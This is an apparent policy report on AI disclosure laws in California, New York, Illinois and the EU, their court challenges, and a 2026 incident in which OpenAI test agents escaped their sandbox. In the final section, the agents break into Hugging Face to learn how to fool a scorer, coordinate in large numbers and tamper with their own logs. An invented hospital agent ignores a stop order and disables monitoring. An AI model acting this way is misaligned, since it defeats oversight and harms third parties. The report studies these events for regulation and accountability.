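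But a document written for experts is hard to make useful to everyone else. A long report on an AI model's dangerous capabilities has no equivalent of a restaurant's letter grade. If one existed, companies would want the best grade, and the graders would face the same pressure as the San Diego inspectors to give it to them.

### Vague plans

The more precise a company's safety plan, the easier it is for a court or regulator to hold the company to it. For example, if a developer promises not to release any model that scores above a stated level on a test of biological weapons knowledge, releasing one is an obvious breach. A breach is hard to prove when the developer promises only to "take appropriate measures", so its lawyers will prefer that wording.

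Kierans and colleagues reply that thorough documentation protects responsible companies. They cite Decker and Rauhut's research with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. This gives only careful companies a reason to be precise, since precision would expose careless ones.

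If careful companies do publish precise plans, however, readers can treat a vague plan as a warning, as they might if one restaurant displayed no hygiene grade on a street where all the others displayed an A. The plans need a common format, because readers can spot what is missing from one only if they know what the others contain. Legislators can help by listing the questions a plan must answer and penalising incomplete answers, even if they don't say which answers are good enough.

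### Trade secrets and security

Some information loses its value once competitors have it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

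California answers that the law, AB 2013, requires only a high-level summary and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes an amicus brief, in which outsiders to the case argue that xAI has already complied and has named no concrete burden. xAI's published summary refers to broad categories such as public internet data and third-party material. That supports the state's claim that the law is not very intrusive, but also suggests that the public learns little.

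Security is a more serious objection to disclosure for catastrophic risks. A detailed account of how a developer protects its models could help a thief, and a full report on a biological weapons test might describe a step that a would-be attacker was missing. SB 53 therefore allows developers to make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The version the Assembly committee analysed requires developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted document for five years.

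Redactions can keep dangerous details from the public, but they could also hide an embarrassing result. A company's justification for a redaction does little to rule this out if only its own employees can compare it with the missing text. Letting a regulator or an independent auditor read the full version is a better check, though the public must then trust that reviewer. A legislature would also have to require the review, because outsiders might never read a document that stays in a company's files for five years.

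### Can the state compel a company to speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. The main test for AI disclosure laws is AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information on 12 topics, including where their training data came from, when they collected it and whether it includes copyrighted material.

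Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

| Test | What it usually covers | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech in general | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
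| Zauderer review, named after a 1985 case | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. In extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the most lenient test, and said that xAI might still win as the case developed.

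xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By November 28 the court had not ruled, and developers still had to comply, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

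Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad victory for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the amicus brief supporting California, thought that xAI would probably lose but that a victory would have enormous consequences.

Nine days before the hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel had ruled on two California laws that require large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions and the financial risks they face from climate change. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) reported that the panel let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, but blocked the rules on indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers, and on climate-related financial risk.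 Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) stresses that the panel ruled on who was likely to win and did not issue a final judgment.

The panel treated companies' disclosures of their own emissions as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It held that the reports on financial risk were different because they required companies to predict an uncertain future and make value judgments about a politically contested subject. It therefore applied strict scrutiny to those reports, which the law failed.

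A law like SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and predictions. A developer reports facts about its own product when it lists the tests it ran, the results and any incidents that occurred. Its assessment of whether releasing the model could cause a catastrophe is a prediction. Before the climate ruling, Sokhansanj and Arnold had advised legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. Lawyers for California could argue that the safety of a product is closer to an ordinary commercial matter than the effect of climate policy on a company's strategy. But before a first catastrophe, regulators may need the prediction most, and a court would be most likely to strike down that part of the law.

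Making the reports confidential may not avoid the constitutional problem. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to assess risks to children, even though the assessments would have gone to the state's attorney general, not the public. Direct regulation may be easier to defend. In the climate case, the panel suggested California could regulate emissions instead. If courts took the same view of AI, the constitutional objection would push a determined legislature from disclosure rules towards binding safety standards, which most developers would like even less.

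### The cost of complying

Opponents of the climate laws predicted massive costs, and those laws did apply to thousands of otherwise unrelated companies. SB 53 applies to very few companies. The bill's author told the Assembly committee that the developers it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their most advanced models. If a developer paid 20 people $500,000 a year each to write and check its reports, the cost would be $10 million a year, or 2% of a $500 million training run.

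That is a small cost if the reports even slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Reducing the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 100,000 a year would be worth $10 million a year. But a report that has no effect is a waste of money. It can also do harm if it takes the best safety researchers away from their research, or if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem and move on. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that disclosure is the politically easy option applies here too, since legislators may choose it over a more effective rule.

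### When the danger has not yet appeared

Disclosure has worked best when organisations had to report things that had already happened and could be counted, and when readers could compare one organisation with another. The strongest evidence comes from water suppliers, which also had a legal standard to meet and generally knew how to meet it.

| What organisations disclose | How readers can judge it | What managers can do about a bad result |
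|---|---|---|
| Pounds of toxic chemicals released | Compare it with last year or with similar plants | Change materials or processes, or the method of estimation |
| Violations of drinking water standards | Compare it with legal limits | Improve treatment and maintenance |
| Restaurant hygiene scores | Compare it with the restaurant next door | Clean the kitchen |
| AI safety frameworks and test results | Compare it mainly with the developer's own promises | Add safeguards, delay the release or change the promise |

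Developers have no past catastrophes to count, so they have to report measures that might be related to the risk, such as how much a model helps a novice with the steps of making a weapon, or how often it evades its controls in tests. These measures are useful only to the extent that they predict the real danger, and without past disasters nobody can check how well they do. A developer may improve its figures without reducing the risk, much as some manufacturers did with the Toxics Release Inventory.

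Precursors to serious harm can partly substitute for evidence from the harm itself. When a company reports that a model escaped a test environment or that a safeguard failed, outsiders can examine an actual event and ask what would have happened if the model had been more capable. If the company had also registered its tests in advance, as researchers register drug trials, outsiders could compare the results with a standard set beforehand, though the company would still have chosen that standard.

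The remaining difficulty is that responding to a bad result could be far more expensive for a developer than for a water supplier. A water supplier can often correct a violation by repairing equipment or changing how it treats the water, and embarrassment may be enough to make it do so. A developer whose tests reveal a danger it does not know how to fix might have to withhold a product worth billions of dollars while its rivals release theirs. Bad publicity would have to be very damaging to outweigh that loss, and investors who stand to profit from the release may not press the developer to hold it back.

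## What do the AI transparency laws require, and how did legislators arrive at them?

California's legislature tried a stronger rule before it settled on disclosure. In 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mostly requires developers to publish their precautions and follow them. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. The European Union requires disclosure too, but it also requires developers to reduce the risks they find.

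### SB 1047 and the argument over pre-harm enforcement

In July 2024 the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that their model would not cause a catastrophe, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance that developers had to consider. The attorney general could sue over an inadequate plan even if the model had harmed nobody. This was pre-harm enforcement, like fining a hotel for having no sprinklers, but there was not yet an agreed standard for which precautions AI developers should take.

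In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only after substantial changes. The company agreed that developers had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks, but it thought the state might require the wrong precautions because researchers were still working out which ones helped. Anthropic's own safety framework was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product.

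Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan but letting them decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could penalise a developer for having no plan, or for not following or misdescribing the plan it had, and could act against imminent catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor plan had contributed to the disaster could be liable even if a terrorist had misused its model.

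Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal. It argued that developers have a duty to investigate dangerous uses of their models and take reasonable steps to prevent them, because they can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, while a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop.

Critics objected that if a developer published a hopeless plan and followed it, the attorney general could do nothing until the danger was imminent or people had died. The threat of liability would also have done little to prevent a disaster far larger than the developer could pay for.

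Anthropic also thought its approach would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in "at their own peril". But a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Van der Merwe and colleagues' comparison with the winner's curse also suggests that the developer most sceptical of the risks is likely to release a dangerous model first.

Anthropic's objection to the original bill was still serious, because a regulator that enforced a bad test could have pushed the whole industry into relying on it. The original bill depended on a new agency quickly hiring people who could tell a good plan from a bad one, while Anthropic's version relied on judges and juries to tell the difference after a disaster.

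Wiener accepted many of the proposed changes that August. He dropped the new agency, changed the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", and let the attorney general seek penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill still required developers to hire independent auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million if that computing power cost $500 million.

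Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, arguing that it would chill the AI economy.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by cost and size, although a smaller model used for a sensitive task might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts to help California develop better rules.

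### From the expert report to SB 53

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, which dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he rewrote it to include the report's ideas on transparency, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes.

The bill became weaker before it passed. One version required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

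Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. Like the bill he vetoed, SB 53 singles out models by size, so Newsom had either changed his mind about his objection to doing so or thought it mattered less for a less strict law.

SB 53 closely resembles the rules Anthropic had proposed for the period before any harm occurs. Developers write their own plans, and the state penalises them for breaking or misdescribing those plans. Some details also match, such as the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had asked for instead of SB 1047's 72 hours.

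But SB 53 leaves out the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. The law does not require courts to consider a developer's safety framework after a catastrophe. California therefore gave up most of the pre-harm enforcement in SB 1047 without getting the stronger liability that Anthropic had proposed in its place.

Ordinary tort law still applies, because SB 53 says its duties do not replace any others. Its opening findings say that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A victim's lawyer could quote that finding to a judge, but it creates no right to compensation.

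### What SB 53 requires

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

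These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal $10 billion in separate scams would fall outside this definition.

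A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it prevents theft of the model's weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for how developers address these subjects. But a developer must comply with its own framework, so any precise promise in it becomes a binding standard. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

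Before or when releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish basic information about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

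**Incident reports.** Frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the same office:

| Incident | Must someone or something come to harm? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, but it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour |

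The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

Only the fourth kind of incident covers precursors to harm. If thieves copied a model that could help design a biological weapon, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. This injury threshold has the same weakness as the chemical accident rule that did not cover Calder's sticking valve.

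**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made a complaint monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

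Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. An engineer outside that group who notices a danger can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking. But many dangerous decisions do not violate SB 53, so the engineer may have no lawbreaking to report.

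**False statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable at the time.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The penalties apply only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller developer that trains a frontier model and then hides an incident.

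### One model under SB 53

Larkspur, an invented developer with revenue of $2 billion a year, begins training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations. It must already have published a safety framework, but it does not have to ask permission or tell anyone about the training. In its framework, Larkspur promises to test how much each model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and to add special safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. Larkspur would break the law if it had no framework, but not by choosing a threshold of 60%, even if most biologists would have chosen 30%.

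During training, Larkspur's model exploits a software bug, escapes its test environment and reads files on another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the engineers find no sign that the model deceived them. Larkspur does not have to report this. According to The Next Web, the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules either. If Larkspur's model had falsified its logs to hide from the monitoring system, the company might have had 15 days to report it. But Larkspur would first have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it has a reason to decide that the risk was not materially higher.

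Larkspur's researchers then use the model in their own work for four months. Larkspur must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments, and it breaks the law if it withholds them. But it may be acting lawfully if it reports that the risk is high and keeps using the model, because SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to order it to stop.

Shortly before release, the model scores 65% on the pathogen test. The special safeguards would take two months to build, and Larkspur expects the delay to cost $100 million. If the company releases the model without them, it would break its own framework and could face a penalty of $1 million, or several million if a court finds several violations. A manager who cared only about money would release the model without the safeguards.

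Larkspur may have an even easier option, which is to raise the threshold in its framework to 70% and then release the model. It would have to publish the new threshold and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 does not require it to publish them before the release, or set a standard for the justification. Larkspur would have to be honest about the change and could not claim that the model had passed the old test.

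Larkspur publishes its report on the day it releases the model. Suppose outside evaluators had a week with the model and found a serious danger. Larkspur has made a false statement if it reports that they found none, but it has complied with its duty to disclose if it describes the danger accurately and releases the model anyway.

Three months later, a hospital is using an AI agent built on the model. The agent ignores an instruction to stop, switches off monitoring equipment, and a patient dies. This appears to be a loss of control that caused a death, so Larkspur has 15 days to report it. If other hospitals use the same agent and their patients are in imminent danger, Larkspur has 24 hours. If it reports late, the maximum penalty for that violation is about four hours of its revenue.

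Suppose instead that a criminal had used the model to plan an attack on the hospital, and one patient had died. Larkspur would probably not have to report the attack, because the criminal was in control and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. In both cases the patient's family could sue under ordinary tort law. They could use Larkspur's framework and its 65% test result as evidence, but SB 53 would not make their case easier to prove.

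### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Much as California had done, New York gave up a safety standard in favor of a transparency rule.

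The remaining differences are mostly in reporting deadlines and oversight staff. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, and New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers. The 12-day difference could matter a great deal if many companies are using a faulty model. Anthropic had argued in 2024 that such a short deadline was more likely to distract people dealing with the incident. A legislature can reduce that problem by accepting a brief first report and asking for details later.

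Illinois added independent audits, which California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026) describes the three states' laws as an apparently coordinated set that shares definitions and core duties, with a different addition in each state. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its framework, which the public cannot do from a summary. However, a developer that commits to too little in its framework can pass the audit and still be dangerous.

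The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for the provider. Providers must test such models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The duty to mitigate is a safety standard, though a vague one.

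A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Like SB 53, it lets each company write its own framework. But a company that signs the code also promises not to go ahead with a model unless it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and it must send its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

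| Law | Main duties | Deadlines and maximum fines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents | 15 days for most incidents, 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with a state oversight office | 72 hours for incidents; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
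| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, with independent audits | An audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; secure the model; report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code, depending on the harm; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |

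For Larkspur, 3% of turnover would be $60 million, 60 times the maximum for one violation in California. A fine that large might change its decision to release a model without the promised safeguards, but not if the delay would cost $100 million and the fine were the only consequence. The code also requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if the breach has hurt no one.

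Other legislators are copying the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, closely tracks the three states' rules. Similar rules make compliance simpler for developers, but their spread is not evidence that they work, because the later legislators were copying a law that had hardly been tried.

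California has also begun to go beyond SB 53. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). An LAist article of the same title (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. That month he also signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

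### How developers have complied

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws with any record of compliance, and that record covers less than a year. Large developers' published frameworks are weak evidence of the law's effect, because most of these developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. California's legislators acknowledged this in the law's findings, adding that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. For companies that had already published a framework, the main change is that the attorney general can now penalise them for not following it.

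The first public dispute over such a breach began in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode,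 which co-sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Whichever side is right, the dispute shows how hard it is to prove a breach of a vague plan. SB 53 protects statements made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices that California still has to make.

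Outside scrutiny worked as its supporters hoped up to the point of a public allegation, which concerned a specific promise and came from people who had read the documents closely. The allegation has not yet led to a ruling, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-ins. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. But the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies, which seems very similar to the conduct that SB 53 forbids.

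One likely reason is that the older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to impose a penalty, but it does not mention an order to change how a developer tests its models, which Bonta is seeking. The unfair competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so breaches of SB 53 may still be part of the case.

Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law because they cannot sue for SB 53's penalties. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

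Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an annual summary of the reports that combines the figures and omits developers' names. A low total could mean that there were few incidents, that developers failed to report them, or that most of what went wrong fell outside the law's four definitions of a reportable incident.

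## What did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show about each approach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. No human had told these agents to attack another company. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. SB 53, California's transparency law, had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In November the state sued OpenAI under much older laws.

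### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the dates below come from the company's own technical report, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

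| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents sending one another messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI staff |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI staff |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack |
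| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible | The public |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that the agents were its own | OpenAI staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI accepts responsibility | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | The public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios. On July 19, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

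OpenAI said in its first statement, OpenAI (2026), that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true only in the narrow sense that OpenAI's staff traced the attack to their own agents, after Hugging Face had already stopped it and told the public. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

According to the same statement, the agents had broken in to steal the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI then asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. The two groups read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had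 also tampered with records of their own actions. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Outside investigators therefore corrected an important part of OpenAI's account, but the company had decided what they could examine. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the review covered only June 26 to July 13, while Forlini gives the period as July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out the first warnings in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

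### Did the transparency rules work?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so whether OpenAI complied depends partly on what it promised in that framework. The April 2025 version required safeguards before release for a model rated "high" on a dangerous capability, but it required safeguards during development only for a model rated "critical". Under that wording, OpenAI could argue that it broke no promise by testing a "high" model with its safeguards off.

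The "critical" rating did have some effect after the attack. In August OpenAI said that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model (Fortune, 2026). But when OpenAI released Astra models in September, the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused it of breaking its framework in February, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

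In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the lawyers Arnold and Llerena examined whether SB 53 required the attack to be reported as a critical safety incident. Only the part of the law's definition that covers models deceiving their developers could apply, because the other parts require actual harm. That part applies only if the model deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

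When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence that agents had tampered with their records makes the first condition easier to meet.

On the second condition, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to see whether agents would deceive it or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself.

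The third condition is the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody, so it fell far short of what the law counts as a catastrophe. But hundreds of agents had worked together against a real company and hidden what they did. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their findings 16 days later. This illustrates a circular problem that Arnold and Llerena identify. Officials may need a detailed report to tell whether an incident is reportable, but the developer has to send one only if the incident is reportable.

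A compulsory report might not have given officials much information anyway. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The report would also have been confidential. If the 15 days had started on July 20, when OpenAI found the evidence, the deadline would have been August 4. OpenAI's voluntary statement came two weeks earlier and gave the public more information.

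SB 53 could have produced an earlier, more useful report if it had required developers to report any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one. A report on the June 27 alert would then have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on June 30, eight days before the attack began. A report on what staff saw in late May would have arrived before the attack under either deadline. Someone at the state agency would still have had to recognise the danger and persuade OpenAI to act, and OpenAI's own staff had looked at the June alert and decided to carry on.

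SB 53 only partly covers testing before release, because it requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when the developer releases that model. OpenAI says the more capable of the two models in the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release, so SB 53 would never have required a public report on it. Axios reports that this prototype carried out most of the break-in.

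The public also cannot check whether OpenAI told the state about the prototype's risks, because summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53.

Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and the bill's text offers some support for this. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. That condition would probably have led to the same argument about how much the attack had increased the risk. The bill's yearly independent audits might have made more difference, because OpenAI could not have set such tight limits on what the auditors examined. But the bill would not have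 required audits until 2026, and an auditor who visited in March would have missed the warnings in May.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, four months after the attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its precautions. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

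The complaint's introduction and press accounts of the state's legal claims do not mention SB 53, the transparency law, and Bonta has not presented the suit as a test of it. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice.

Much of the complaint concerns the difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. If OpenAI had promised nothing, the state could still have argued that its testing was a nuisance, but the deception case would have been much weaker. Supporters of transparency rules hope published promises will be used this way, although the state is relying on OpenAI's general assurances as well as its formal policies.

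The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, the disclosure law had revealed at most a third of the incidents that the later investigation uncovered. The incidents may include minor escapes as well as serious attacks, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

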